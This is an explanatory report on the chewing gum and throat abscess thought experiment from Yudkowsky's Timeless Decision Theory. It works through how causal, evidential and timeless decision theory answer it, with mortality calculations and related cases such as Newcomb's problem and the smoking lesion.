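# The Chewing Gum and Throat Abscess Problem

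## The case and where it comes from

The chewing gum and throat abscess problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people should choose when they don't know all the relevant facts. In it, a fictional gene called CGTA makes its carriers prone both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, but chewing gum protects against abscesses. A person who doesn't know whether they carry the gene has to decide whether to chew. Chewing would help protect them, but it would also be evidence that they have the gene, because most people who chew have it. Theories of rational choice differ on whether such evidence should count against an act.

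The case comes from *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what was then the Singularity Institute in San Francisco. Yudkowsky presented it alongside Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle about a predictor and two boxes. Many people who would chew the gum would also turn down a sure $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, and it is hard to justify making both choices.

### The two studies

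The story opens with a medical study in which 90% of people who chewed gum died of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with only 10% of those who didn't chew gum. The researchers wonder whether saliva running down the throat wears away the cells' defenses against bacteria. At this point Yudkowsky asks whether you would chew gum, and on this evidence the sensible answer is no.

Then a different team publishes a genetic study. Most gum chewers, it turns out, carry CGTA, and the team sorts the deaths by gene as well as by habit:

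| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Carries CGTA | 89% die | 99% die |
| Does not carry CGTA | 8% die | 11% die |

In both rows, chewing gum lowers the risk of an abscess, by ten percentage points for carriers and three for everyone else. The geneticists also report a test-tube experiment in which saliva produced by chewing gum kills the bacteria that form the abscesses, which is roughly the opposite of what the earlier researchers had guessed.

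That leaves the question of why a protective habit should turn up mainly in the people who most need protecting. The team's hypothesis is natural selection, and Yudkowsky works it out in a footnote. Suppose CGTA stays in the population, perhaps because the mutation is very common or because the gene brings some other benefit. Any further mutation that softens its harm will then tend to spread. One such mutation would let CGTA switch on other genes that lead its bearer to chew gum. In the end CGTA confers both the weakness and the habit that partly makes up for it. (The footnote speaks of throat cancer, not abscesses, presumably a leftover from the smoking story that the gum replaced.)

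The pattern is less strange than it looks. People who take heart medicine have more heart attacks than people who don't, and nobody concludes that the medicine causes them. Unlike heart patients, the gum chewers chew gum without having been diagnosed.

### Why chewers die more often

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every group of a population reverses when the groups are pooled. It happens here because the pooled death rates weight carriers and non-carriers very differently. Most chewers carry the gene, so their overall rate is close to the 89% for chewers with the gene, while most non-chewers lack it, so their overall rate is close to the 11% for non-chewers without it. Comparing the pooled rates is therefore mostly a comparison of carriers with non-carriers, and is little evidence about the effect of gum.

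A little algebra shows how much the gene and the habit have to overlap. Let *p* be the share of carriers among chewers and *q* the share of carriers among non-chewers. In percent, the table gives

- death rate of chewers = 89*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 + 81*p*
- death rate of non-chewers = 99*q* + 11(1 − *q*) = 11 + 88*q*

If the gene had no connection with chewing, *p* would equal *q*, and chewers would die less often whatever that shared value was. Chewers die more often once 81*p* exceeds 3 + 88*q*. When 10% of non-chewers are carriers, gum looks harmful if more than about 15% of chewers are carriers. A modest difference in carrier rates is enough because the gene has a much larger effect than the gum.

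The same two lines show a small error in the paper. The chewers' rate can't exceed 89%, even if every chewer carries the gene, and the non-chewers' rate can't fall below 11%, yet the outcome study reported 90% and 10%. Yudkowsky offers the table as the explanation of those earlier rates, and it can't produce them, though sampling different people could account for a one-point difference between the studies. Changing the rates to 89% and 11% would not fully fix the problem, because then all chewers would have to carry the gene and no non-chewers could, leaving the geneticists nobody from whom to compute the other two cells.

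The argument does not depend on the exact rates. A consistent version only needs to add how common the gene is and how often carriers and non-carriers chew gum, which the paper leaves out. The rest of this report assumes that half the population carries CGTA, and that 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers chew gum. Among 10,000 people, the deaths are then as follows.

| | Chewers | Deaths among them | Non-chewers | Deaths among them |
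|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 4,500 | 4,005 | 500 | 495 |
| Non-carriers | 500 | 40 | 4,500 | 495 |
| Everyone | 5,000 | 4,045 | 5,000 | 990 |

The overall death rate is 80.9% for chewers and 19.8% for non-chewers, even though chewing gum helps both carriers of the gene and non-carriers. Nine in ten chewers are carriers, compared with one in ten non-chewers, so whether a person chews gum is good evidence of whether they carry the gene.

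### Newcomb's problem and three theories of choice

In Newcomb's problem, a being with a superb record of predicting people's choices puts two boxes in front of you. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. The predictor put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. The predictor has already left, and nothing you do now can change the contents.

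In Yudkowsky's version, you have watched a thousand games and the predictor was right every time. Robert Nozick, the Harvard philosopher who first published the problem in 1969, required only that you have "enormous confidence" in the predictor. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) sets the predictor's accuracy at 90% for its calculations and notes that both of Nozick's boxes were opaque, which makes no difference to the problem.

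This problem resembles the gum case. Taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 richer whatever the opaque box holds, and chewing lowers your risk whatever your genes are. Philosophers call such an act dominant. But people who take both boxes nearly always find the opaque one empty, and most people who chew turn out to be carriers. Yudkowsky writes that a friend would be alarmed to hear that you had decided to chew, just as she would be sad to hear that you had taken both boxes.

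An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that she does it. She takes only one box and, at first sight, does not chew the gum. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what she can expect it to bring about. On this view, she should take both boxes and chew the gum, since neither act changes the hidden fact. *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker 1972), an early source of CDT, suggests that what matters in deliberation is what will happen if one acts.

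Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of the abstract computation that its decision carries out. Yudkowsky argues that such an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and chews the gum, and that human intuition is right to favor both choices.

### Nozick's examples

The physicist William Newcomb devised the two-box puzzle. Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002) reports that Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party, through a mutual friend at Princeton. Nozick's 1969 essay on the puzzle also contains the first problems similar to the gum case. Yudkowsky describes the gum dilemma as essentially identical to an unnamed problem in that essay. That is fair, though more than one problem in the essay could be the one he means.

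The nearest case, as Schmidtz and Wright retell it, is about an inherited disease. Joe knows that his father is either Stu, who died of the disease, or Tom, who did not have it. The disease is genetically linked to a leaning toward academic life. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but he reasons that if he goes into athletics, he is less likely to be Stu's son and so less likely to fall ill. His choice cannot change who his father is, and Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on the basis of such reasoning.

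Nozick was less satisfied with the example than later writers have been. In a note to the essay, he concedes that it is "not fully satisfactory". If Joe prefers the academic life, that preference should be as strong a sign of the inherited tendency as the choice would be, so choosing athletics in spite of it doesn't reassure him. The example seems to need an inherited tendency to *decide* in a certain way, which Joe could detect only from his parents' genes or from his actual decision, and Nozick did not see clearly how to fill in the details. Defenders of EDT later based the tickle defense on much the same observation.

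Nozick uses two other examples when he challenges one-boxers to say how Newcomb's problem differs from cases in which they would choose the dominant act. One is about a vaccine. The other is about two brothers and a gene that disposes its bearers to choose the dominant act, so that what one brother does is evidence of what the other will do. Yudkowsky quotes the challenge and adds in brackets that both are examples of "Solomon's Problem". The label fits the causal pattern of the brothers' case, in which a gene is behind both the act and the thing the agent cares about, but the case need not involve illness. In another note, Nozick admits he felt for a moment that he had made the vaccine case too well, and that perhaps the non-dominant act was right there.

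### King Solomon and the smoking lesion

The name "Solomon's problem" goes back to a 1978 paper by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, which tells a story about King David and Bathsheba and then one about Solomon. Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. He knows that uncharismatic rulers often do such things and are often overthrown, while charismatic rulers seldom do such things or get overthrown. He also knows that such deeds don't cause the revolts. Uncharismatic rulers fall because of their sneaky and ignoble bearing, so sending for the woman would only be a sign of a coming revolt. The LessWrong post *Does Evidential Decision Theory really fail Solomon's Problem?* notes that the story requires Solomon to care more about keeping his throne than about the woman, since otherwise the sign would give him no reason to hold back.

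Yudkowsky names the whole class after Solomon and takes this to be its most common name. Philosophers also speak of medical Newcomb problems, in which a hidden bodily condition causes both an act and an illness. Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 book is the classic statement of the evidential view, describes Newcomb problems in his chapter *Decision* as those in which acts look like mere symptoms of conditions you would promote or prevent if you could.

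The best-known medical case is the smoking lesion, which Egan's *Some counterexamples to causal decision theory* treats as standard and representative of many others. In the version in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a gene variant causes both smoking and lung cancer by separate routes, and smoking itself is harmless. You slightly prefer to smoke, and you very much want to avoid cancer. Almost everyone agrees that it would be a mistake to abstain in order to avoid evidence that you have the gene variant.

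This story began as a serious scientific claim, though Yudkowsky mentions it as something the tobacco industry is reputed to have argued. *The Smoke-Filled Debate*, a chapter of *The Book of Why*, lists the possibility that unmeasured factors cause both nicotine craving and lung cancer as one of the most important scientific arguments against the view that smoking causes cancer. Schmidtz and Wright call the genetic version the Fisher smoking hypothesis, after the statistician Ronald Fisher.

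Fisher's hypothesis was an empirical claim that turned out to be false. In the lesion story, it is stipulated to be true, and that changes the advice. Schmidtz and Wright argue that someone unsure whether smoking causes cancer should not smoke, however neat the dominance argument is, because the causal question matters most. The gum story puts the reader first in a position of uncertainty about the cause and then in one of certainty. After the outcome study, you have a correlation and a guess about its cause, as a smoker did in the 1950s. The philosophical problem begins only after the genetic study and the test-tube evidence settle the cause.

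Writers still disagree about what the lesion does to a person. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) distinguishes a lesion that affects the desire to smoke from one that affects the rule a person uses to decide, and recommends smoking in both cases. The second version is close to what Nozick asked for in his note. Yudkowsky writes only that carriers have a tendency to chew gum, which fits either version.

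### Why gum

Yudkowsky dropped the older stories because their premises conflict with what readers already believe. Smoking does cause lung cancer, and nobody thinks that taking other people's wives has no bearing on whether a king keeps his throne. Psychologists have found that people working through a syllogism about familiar things often give the common-sense conclusion instead of the one that follows. A reader of the smoking lesion may likewise refuse the cigarette because smoking causes cancer, even though in the story it does not. Few people have prior opinions about gum and throat abscesses. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Smoking lesion* also calls the smoking version needlessly confusing and suggests replacing it with a case about toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection. Yudkowsky nevertheless returned to the smoking version in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), written with Nate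 Soares.

Replacing smoking with chewing gum also changes the agent's reason to act. In the smoking lesion, the only reason to smoke is that the agent enjoys it, and in *Functional Decision Theory* the lesion affects that reason directly by determining whether the agent likes smoking. The reason to chew gum is that it lowers the risk of death, which applies even to someone who hates gum. The benefit of chewing and the bad news it brings are both measured by the chance of dying before 50.

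## The causal and evidential answers

### Gum is better either way

The causal argument for chewing gum is that chewing can't change your genes and that it is the dominant choice, because it lowers your risk whether or not you have CGTA.

The second premise matters because dominance alone can justify absurd conclusions. A driver might reason that she will either die in a crash or get home safely, that a seat belt is a nuisance in both cases, and that she should therefore leave it off. She overlooks that wearing the belt affects which case she ends up in. Causal and evidential theorists agree that the dominance principle must be restricted to rule out such arguments, but they disagree about how. As Weirich (2015) explains in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed's book defending EDT, causal theorists apply the principle whenever the act has no causal influence on the facts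 in question, while Ahmed applies it only when the act is no evidence about those facts. Chewing gum meets the causal condition but, at first sight, not the evidential one, so dominance alone can't settle the dispute.

Yudkowsky sets out the causal calculation with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. One arrow runs from CGTA to chewing, and others run from both of these to throat abscesses. To evaluate an act, a causal agent deletes the arrow from the gene to her choice and then supposes that she chews. Her chance of having the gene stays the same as anyone else's:

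P(death if you chew) = P(CGTA) × P(death | chew, CGTA) + P(no CGTA) × P(death | chew, no CGTA)

The vertical bar means "given". When half the population carries the gene, the two risks are

- if you chew: 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5%
- if you don't: 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

Researchers would expect these same death rates in a trial that assigned gum chewing by coin toss, since the two groups would have about the same proportion of carriers.

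The advice doesn't depend on the figure of one half. If *g* is your chance of having the gene, chewing lowers your risk by 3 + 7*g* percentage points, which is always positive. Suppose a causal agent notices herself reaching for the gum and concludes that she is 90% likely to be a carrier. This is bad news, but chewing would still lower her risk from 90.2% to 80.9%, so she chews.

### Why gum avoiders live longer

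An obvious objection to causal reasoning is that people who follow its advice and chew gum die of abscesses far more often than people who avoid gum. In the example population, abscesses kill 80.9% of chewers and 19.8% of non-chewers.

Yudkowsky thinks that CDT's poor results in Newcomb's problem count against it, but he doesn't accept the same objection in the gum case. A carrier who chews gum will predictably do worse than non-carriers who avoid it, but they would do better than her whatever she or they decided. She therefore has no reason to wish that she made decisions differently, though she may wish that she had different genes. The fair comparison is with other carriers, who die 99% of the time if they avoid gum and 89% of the time if they chew it.

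*Decision theory and “winning”*, a LessWrong post that began as a draft for a decision theory FAQ, explains how causal theorists use the same point to defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, though it doesn't take their side. It quotes a dialogue by the philosopher James Joyce between Rachel, who takes both boxes, and Irene, who takes one and gets rich. Rachel admits that she would like to be the type of person for whom the predictor leaves a million dollars, but she only wishes she had Irene's options, without endorsing Irene's choice. The post adds that a non-chewer could similarly taunt a chewer by asking why someone so smart isn't healthy. The chewer could rightly answer that non-chewers tend to have better genes, which makes them luckier but no more rational. Two-boxers say the same about one-boxers who get the million.

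The post also quotes a reply from Ahmed and Huw Price, who argue that it is rational to adopt a strategy if everyone knows it does better on average. Taken at face value, this principle would also rule out chewing gum, so anyone who uses it to support taking one box has to say which averages count. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that higher average returns show little, because for almost any two theories, each does better than the other in some cases.

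The gum case shows that one group can do better than another without having chosen better, but not that one-boxers are such a group. To show that they are, a two-boxer has to argue that the predictor's response to a person's type is like the luck of inheriting a gene, which one-boxers deny.

### The evidential calculation

Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, sums up the rival view as the advice to think about what your decisions reveal instead of what they cause. An evidential agent leaves the arrow from gene to choice in place and treats her own chewing as information, much as an insurer would. Her formula differs from the causal one only in the probability of the gene:

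P(death | chew) = P(CGTA | chew) × P(death | chew, CGTA) + P(no CGTA | chew) × P(death | chew, no CGTA)

Supposing that she chews raises her probability of having CGTA from 50% to 90%, and supposing that she doesn't lowers it to 10%. The risks are then

- if you chew: 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9%
- if you don't: 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8%

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) avoids gum. The odds she relies on are correct for a stranger about whom you know only whether they chew, and an insurer who ignored them would lose money. Weirich reports that Ahmed also regards EDT as the simpler theory, because it doesn't rely on information about causes.

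The trouble with this answer is that an agent who could take a genetic test would chew gum whatever the result, yet she avoids gum as long as she doesn't know the result. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What’s Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* describes a vaccine case with the same pattern and calls the conclusion ridiculous. Another commenter replies that the fault is in the probabilities, not in EDT. The people in the survey chose whether to get vaccinated, so the raw infection rates are a poor guide to what will happen to a particular person who gets the vaccine. The best-known defense of EDT relies on a similar argument.

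### The tickle defense

An evidential agent should use all of her evidence. The 90% figure is right for a stranger if all she knows about him is that he chews gum, but she knows more than that about herself. The philosopher Ellery Eells based a defense of EDT on this point in the early 1980s.

1. CGTA must cause chewing by some route, and the most plausible one is an urge to chew gum.
2. You can notice whether you have this urge.
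3. You therefore get the news about your genes from the urge, before you decide anything.
4. Among people with the same urge, those who chew are no more likely to be carriers than those who don't. The urge screens off the choice from the gene.
5. The only news left for the choice to bring is that gum protects you, so you should chew.

The first step fits the gum story well. Evolution would have produced the tendency to chew long before anyone published a genetic study, so the gene presumably makes people like gum rather than making them easier to persuade with medical research.

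In Yudkowsky's presentation, the urge reveals the gene completely, so you know which row of the mortality table you are in, and chewing gum is better in both rows. The defense also works if the urge is a less reliable sign. Suppose that 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers feel the urge, and that until now people have chewed gum exactly when they felt it. These assumptions give the same overall death rates as before. Because the gene affects chewing only through the urge, the risks for someone who knows whether she has the urge are as follows.

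| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Feels the urge (90% likely to be a carrier) | 80.9% | 90.2% |
| Does not feel it (10% likely to be a carrier) | 16.1% | 19.8% |

An agent who ignores her urge compares the 80.9% risk for a chewer who has the urge with the 19.8% risk for a non-chewer who lacks it. An agent who takes her urge into account compares chewing with not chewing in the same row, and gum lowers her risk by 9.3 percentage points if she has the urge and 3.7 if she doesn't. Half of the population has the urge, so averaging the two rows gives a risk of 48.5% with gum and 55% without it, the same figures that the causal agent calculated.

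Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the general argument. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. If the gene can affect her act only through these, then given T, carriers and non-carriers are equally likely to perform the act. Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so given T, those who perform the act and those who don't are equally likely to be carriers. An evidential agent who knows T therefore uses the same probabilities as a causal agent and makes the same choice.

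Yudkowsky also illustrates the defense with a gene that makes people both like grapes and burst into flames. If you find that you want grapes, you already have the evidence that you carry the gene, so you may as well eat them.

*What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the agent's reasons. In the smoking lesion, abstaining because you can't stand tobacco is good news, but abstaining to avoid cancer is neutral, because people who enjoy smoking but give it up fare just as badly as lifelong smokers. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* reconstructs a related argument by Ahmed. Suppose you know that smoking is worse news than abstaining, and that this will be your reason if you abstain. Abstaining then reveals that you are inclined to follow EDT, which has no bearing on whether you have the gene. So smoking isn't worse news, which contradicts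 the supposition.

The LessWrong essay *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* argues that the tickle defense doesn't apply to the standard medical case, and that evidential reasoning gives the winning answer there without it.

### When the urge goes unnoticed

The defense fails if the gene affects behavior without producing an urge, or if the agent can't detect the urge. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a case of the first kind, in which the gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to actual smoking. Ahmed answers that in this case you can only choose to try to smoke. Trying is no evidence of the gene, so an evidential agent should try. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* accepts this answer.

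Undetected urges are harder to deal with. Ahmed suggests, citing Paul Horwich, that an agent who didn't know her own beliefs and desires couldn't apply a decision rule at all. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* rejects this. EDT requires an agent to choose the act that is best given her actual beliefs and desires, and she could do this reliably without knowing anything about them. The post uses a version of the smoking lesion to show what can then go wrong. In it, you believe that the gene causes a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. You don't have the gene, but you don't know this, and as in the original story you care far more about avoiding cancer than about smoking. You think everyone with the gene smokes, so not smoking would be excellent news, and an evidential agent abstains. The post calls this bad advice, but expresses some doubt about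 whether the case is coherent.

David Lewis, a leading causal theorist, made a broader version of the complaint. He granted that a fully rational agent with full self-knowledge could never face a Newcomb problem, but he thought a decision theory should also give good advice to people who can't quite tell how strong their desires are. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) replies that CDT is also demanding, since an agent has to weigh every relevant causal relationship. It argues that we should compare the best version of each theory and separately ask how well real people could follow them. That is a reasonable way to compare the theories, but it is little help to someone who can't tell whether she wants the gum.

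### Treating a tentative decision as evidence

Eells's metatickle defense is meant for agents who can't detect an urge. It replaces the felt urge with facts about the agent's beliefs and desires, which she can discover by deliberating. Eells assumed that a hidden cause can make a rational person act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best, and that she believes this. He thought the cause wouldn't noticeably affect which decision rule she followed, because her training and other influences would have a much larger effect.

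Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, describes the procedure, in which the agent works out which act looks better and leans toward it. She then treats this leaning as new evidence, recalculates, and adjusts her leaning, repeating these steps until nothing changes.

In the gum case, she begins with the evidential calculation and leans toward avoiding gum. This leaning already suggests that she isn't a carrier, so her final choice is weaker evidence of whether she has the gene than it was before. At the start, the probability that she has CGTA is 80 percentage points higher if she chews than if she doesn't. Chewing becomes the better choice once this gap falls below about 8 points, though the exact threshold depends on how likely she now thinks she is to have the gene.

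Yudkowsky's first complaint is that this process may never settle, because the agent has to assign probabilities to her own decisions and sometimes revise them sharply. The philosopher Brian Skyrms found a different problem, which Huttegger explains. In Skyrms's model, an agent gradually becomes more inclined toward whichever act currently looks better, and the gap closes as she becomes certain of either act. Skyrms applied the model to Newcomb's problem, but it works similarly for gum. An undecided agent sees a large gap and drifts toward avoiding gum. As she nears certainty, the gap closes, gum starts to look better, and she drifts back. She settles where the two acts look equally good, almost sure that she should avoid gum but never certain. If she had started nearly certain that she would chew, she would have settled on chewing.

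Eells replied that agents often need to decide quickly, and that this urgency pushes them out of indecision. Huttegger objects that an agent's impatience isn't part of the preferences EDT uses, so Eells had in effect proposed a new theory. It is also unclear why urgency would push the agent toward the dominant act rather than away from it.

Huttegger's own solution changes a different assumption. In his model, the gap keeps shrinking for as long as the agent deliberates, even while her leaning stays the same, because she keeps learning about her own attitudes. She therefore doesn't stop when she reaches the point of indecision. The gap shrinks a little more, the dominant act looks slightly better, and she moves toward it. In Newcomb's problem she ends up taking both boxes, and by the same reasoning she would end up chewing gum.

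This is a better model of reflection than Skyrms's, because an agent who finds two options equally good has no reason to stop learning about herself. But it assumes that thinking provides the missing information. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* questions this in discussing a similar suggestion by Ahmed. If you are only fairly confident that you will smoke, learning that you will is still bad news. If you are certain, smoking is no longer news, but you have already made up your mind and can't sensibly evaluate the alternative.

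The metatickle defense also fails in some problems even if deliberation works as Eells hoped. In Sobel's Popcorn Problem, an evidential agent is nearly sure that a cinema has sold out of popcorn. She also believes that a subliminal message appears on the screen whenever there is popcorn, and that she will almost certainly go and buy some if and only if the message influences her. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn, so she leans toward going. Noticing this makes her more confident that there is popcorn, and further deliberation strengthens her inclination to go, even though her initial beliefs favored staying in her seat. The defense fails here because neither act is dominant. Khan finds that Huttegger's model also fails to make the two theories agree reliably in another problem without a dominant act. These examples count against the defense as a general repair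 of EDT, but they don't affect its answer to the gum problem, where chewing is dominant.

### Gum and boxes together

Yudkowsky's second complaint is that Eells's agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Eells reasoned that if someone can predict her choice, whatever in her mind makes this possible must work through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows what these are, taking one box tells her nothing more about what the opaque box contains, so she may as well take the extra $1,000. Eells saw this result as a strength of his theory. Yudkowsky notes that most decision theorists at the time thought it rational to take both boxes, so agreeing with them seemed to count in favor of a form of EDT.

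Yudkowsky recommends chewing the gum and taking one box. You could reach both answers by using the tickle defense for the gum but not for the boxes. He objects that nobody has formalized such a policy, and that it would need a reason for treating the two cases differently.

Some defenders of EDT, such as Ahmed, use the tickle defense for medical cases but recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* does the same. It argues that an accurate predictor foresees your choice whatever your motives are, so even when you know your motives, taking one box is still evidence that the opaque box contains the million. But the link between smoking and the lesion holds for people who smoke because they like it, and is little evidence about someone who decides on other grounds.

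Huttegger's model allows this combination in some cases. An agent may believe that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she could learn by reflecting. Her choice would then still be evidence about the opaque box after she finished deliberating, and she might take only that box. Huttegger thinks this agent's position is uncomfortable, because she believes that something other than her own reasons is influencing what she does. The same agent would chew the gum, provided that CGTA can influence her only through an urge she can notice.

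## The timeless answer

Timeless decision theory (TDT) also recommends chewing the gum. Yudkowsky reaches that answer by examining a difficulty in the story that the causal and evidential calculations both leave out.

### A correlation that disappears

Suppose that everyone who reads the genetic study reasons causally. They then all chew gum, whether or not they carry the CGTA gene, so an observer who knows that a woman has read the study learns nothing more about her genes from hearing that she chews. The same is true if the readers are evidential agents who use the tickle defense. Chewing still predicts the gene among people who haven't read the study.

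Any rule that gives every reader the same advice removes the correlation between gum and abscesses among readers. Causal reasoning does this, and so does the evidential rule that tells them all to avoid gum. *Functional Decision Theory* concedes this about the smoking lesion. In a population of evidential agents nobody would smoke, so smoking couldn't be correlated with the lesion. An evidential agent who worries about the correlation must therefore live among people who decide differently from her, without knowing that they do.

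The gene can stay linked to informed people's choices only if carriers and non-carriers still choose differently after reading the same study. How they decide, or what they want, must then depend at least partly on the gene.

### Louie and the two procedures

Yudkowsky imagines a world in which most people are evidential reasoners by instinct and never take their own urges into account. About 50,000 years ago, its first statisticians began drawing tables of clinical outcomes on cave walls, and people gave up gum to convince themselves that they lacked the gene. This harmed carriers, who most needed gum's protection. He suggests that the gene survived anyway, perhaps because it also made carriers sexually attractive. Then a mutation spread that made carriers, and only carriers, decide in a different way.

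In this world, non-carriers run an evidential procedure, E, which leads them to avoid gum, while carriers run another procedure, X, which leads them to chew it. Louie is a carrier. He knows that gum protects against abscesses, and that people who avoid it live longer because they are evidential reasoners without the gene. He may or may not know that he is a carrier.

The repair makes the correlation perfect. Every chewer is a carrier and no non-chewer is, so 89% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die. It also empties two cells of the geneticists' table, the ones for carriers who avoid gum and non-carriers who chew it. Louie would have to get the 99% and 8% figures for those cells from an experiment or from very old records.

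Yudkowsky then argues that the carriers share more than a habit. Mary asks whether Mary should chew gum, and Norman asks whether Norman should. With "I" in place of both names, they are asking the same question, and they answer it by the same method, so anyone who learned Norman's answer could infer Mary's. Yudkowsky proposes treating both as carrying out a single abstract computation.

### What the gene decides

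He motivates this with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in each but haven't worked out the product. You know only that it is 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each answer a 50% chance. The displays will agree, so the chance of seeing 669,186 on both is also 50%. An ordinary causal diagram puts it at 25%, because your full knowledge of the starting states makes the two displays independent in the diagram. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the unknown product, with an arrow to each display. The node stands for your uncertainty about the result of a calculation, not a physical influence on the calculators, but it behaves in the diagram much as a hidden common cause would.

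TDT gives an agent's own decision the same kind of node. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a summary he posted on LessWrong, describes the method. The agent draws a causal diagram that includes the unknown outputs of computations, and accounts for what she knows about the starting state of her decision process. She then evaluates each option by setting the output of that process to the option and working out what would follow.

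In the diagram for the gum problem, CGTA has one arrow to throat abscesses and another to the act of chewing or not chewing. E and X each have an arrow to the act, and the calculation also needs an arrow from the act to abscesses, since gum protects against them. In people without CGTA the act depends only on E, and in people with it the act depends only on X. No arrow connects the gene to E or X. The gene determines which procedure a person runs but not what that procedure outputs, just as a coin toss could determine which of two sums a pupil does without affecting the answer to either.

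In the diagram, chewing is still evidence of the gene, so anyone who sees Louie chew, including Louie, should conclude that he is probably a carrier. But supposing a different output for X is not the same as seeing him chew, and it doesn't change the probability of the gene.

Yudkowsky describes these beliefs in words, and the mortality table supplies the numbers. If Louie knows that he runs X, changing its output from "chew" to "avoid" raises his risk of death from 89% to 99%. If he thinks he is equally likely to be running X or E, and E's output stays at "avoid", his risks are

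- if X outputs "chew": 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 11% = 50%
- if X outputs "avoid": 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

The causal agent in the previous section also thought she had a 50% chance of being a carrier, and she estimated her risk from chewing at 48.5%. Her estimate included the small benefit of gum to non-carriers because she imagined herself chewing whichever genes she had. Louie changes only the output of X, which makes no difference to him if he is running E.

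| Output of X | Risk if E outputs "avoid" | Risk if E outputs "chew" |
|---|---|---|
| Chew | 50% | 48.5% |
| Avoid | 55% | 53.5% |

X does five points better in both columns, so Louie doesn't need to know what E outputs. If *p* is the chance that he runs X, chewing lowers his risk by 10*p* percentage points. This advantage shrinks as *p* falls, but it never becomes a disadvantage.

### One computation with two outputs

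An evidential agent in Louie's world compares chewers' 89% risk with non-chewers' 11% risk and wishes she had avoided gum, because then she would probably not have the gene. Yudkowsky thinks the world she wishes for is impossible, because it changes one carrier's decision but none of the others'. If all carriers run X, then X would have to output "avoid" for her and "chew" for the rest, which is like 678 × 987 having one value in Mongolia and another on Neptune.

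To imagine the change consistently, she has to imagine it for every carrier at once. The whole population then avoids gum, so avoiding it is no evidence about anyone's genes. Half of the people who avoid gum are carriers, and the average risk is 55% rather than 11%. Abstaining had looked attractive because few abstainers died, but that was true only while carriers kept chewing.

Yudkowsky admits that timeless agents also imagine impossible worlds. If X is a fixed computation that outputs "chew", then a world in which it outputs "avoid" is as impossible as one in which the product is 669,168. He argues that an agent who hasn't finished deciding doesn't yet know which of her options is impossible. He objects only to imagining a world that the agent can already see is contradictory.

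In Newcomb's problem the same test counts against the causal agent. Yudkowsky imagines a person called Andy whose mind runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy, runs the copy to see what it chooses, and fills the opaque box only if the copy takes one box. At 8 a.m. Andy chooses. A causal agent in Andy's place treats the contents of the box as fixed. When he asks what would happen if he took one box instead of two, he imagines that he and his copy output different answers to the same computation. A timeless agent imagines changing the output of that computation, which changes both the copy's choice and Andy's, so he expects $1,000,000 if the output is "one box" and $1,000 if it is "both boxes".

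The two problems differ in which nodes the computation has arrows to. Andy's computation has one arrow to his act and another that leads, through the copy, to the contents of the box. X has an arrow to Louie's act but none to his genes, because a mutation made Louie run X and nobody ran X to decide whether he should have the mutation.

The argument against the evidential wish is weaker than it looks. Suppose Louie doesn't know which procedure he runs. If he found himself avoiding gum, he would conclude that he runs E. In that world, X outputs "chew" for every carrier, E outputs "avoid" for everyone else, and Louie is not a carrier. This is consistent, and a contradiction arises only if Louie is certain that he runs X and still thinks that avoiding gum would be a sign of good genes.

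The remaining complaint is one that causal theorists also make. Finding out that you run E would be good news, but choosing to avoid gum doesn't make it so. TDT supports this complaint because its diagram has no arrow from X to the gene, and CDT supports it because its diagram has no arrow from the act to the gene. The shared computation matters a great deal in Newcomb's problem but very little here.

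### Gaps in the paper's treatment

Yudkowsky presents the world of E and X as "one possible mechanism" for Solomon's problem. Under another mechanism, the gene gives carriers an urge to chew, as the tickle defense assumes. A timeless agent would then treat the urge as part of the starting state of her computation. She would compare chewing with not chewing among people who have the urge, and would chew.

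According to the paper's abstract, TDT gives the causal answer in Solomon's problem, but the discussion of Louie ends before Yudkowsky introduces TDT's decision rule. He later describes the rule informally and works through Newcomb's problem, putting off a formal version because he wants to add further steps. The calculation above applies the same rule to the gum diagram. This leaves little room for error because the diagram already fixes what depends on X.

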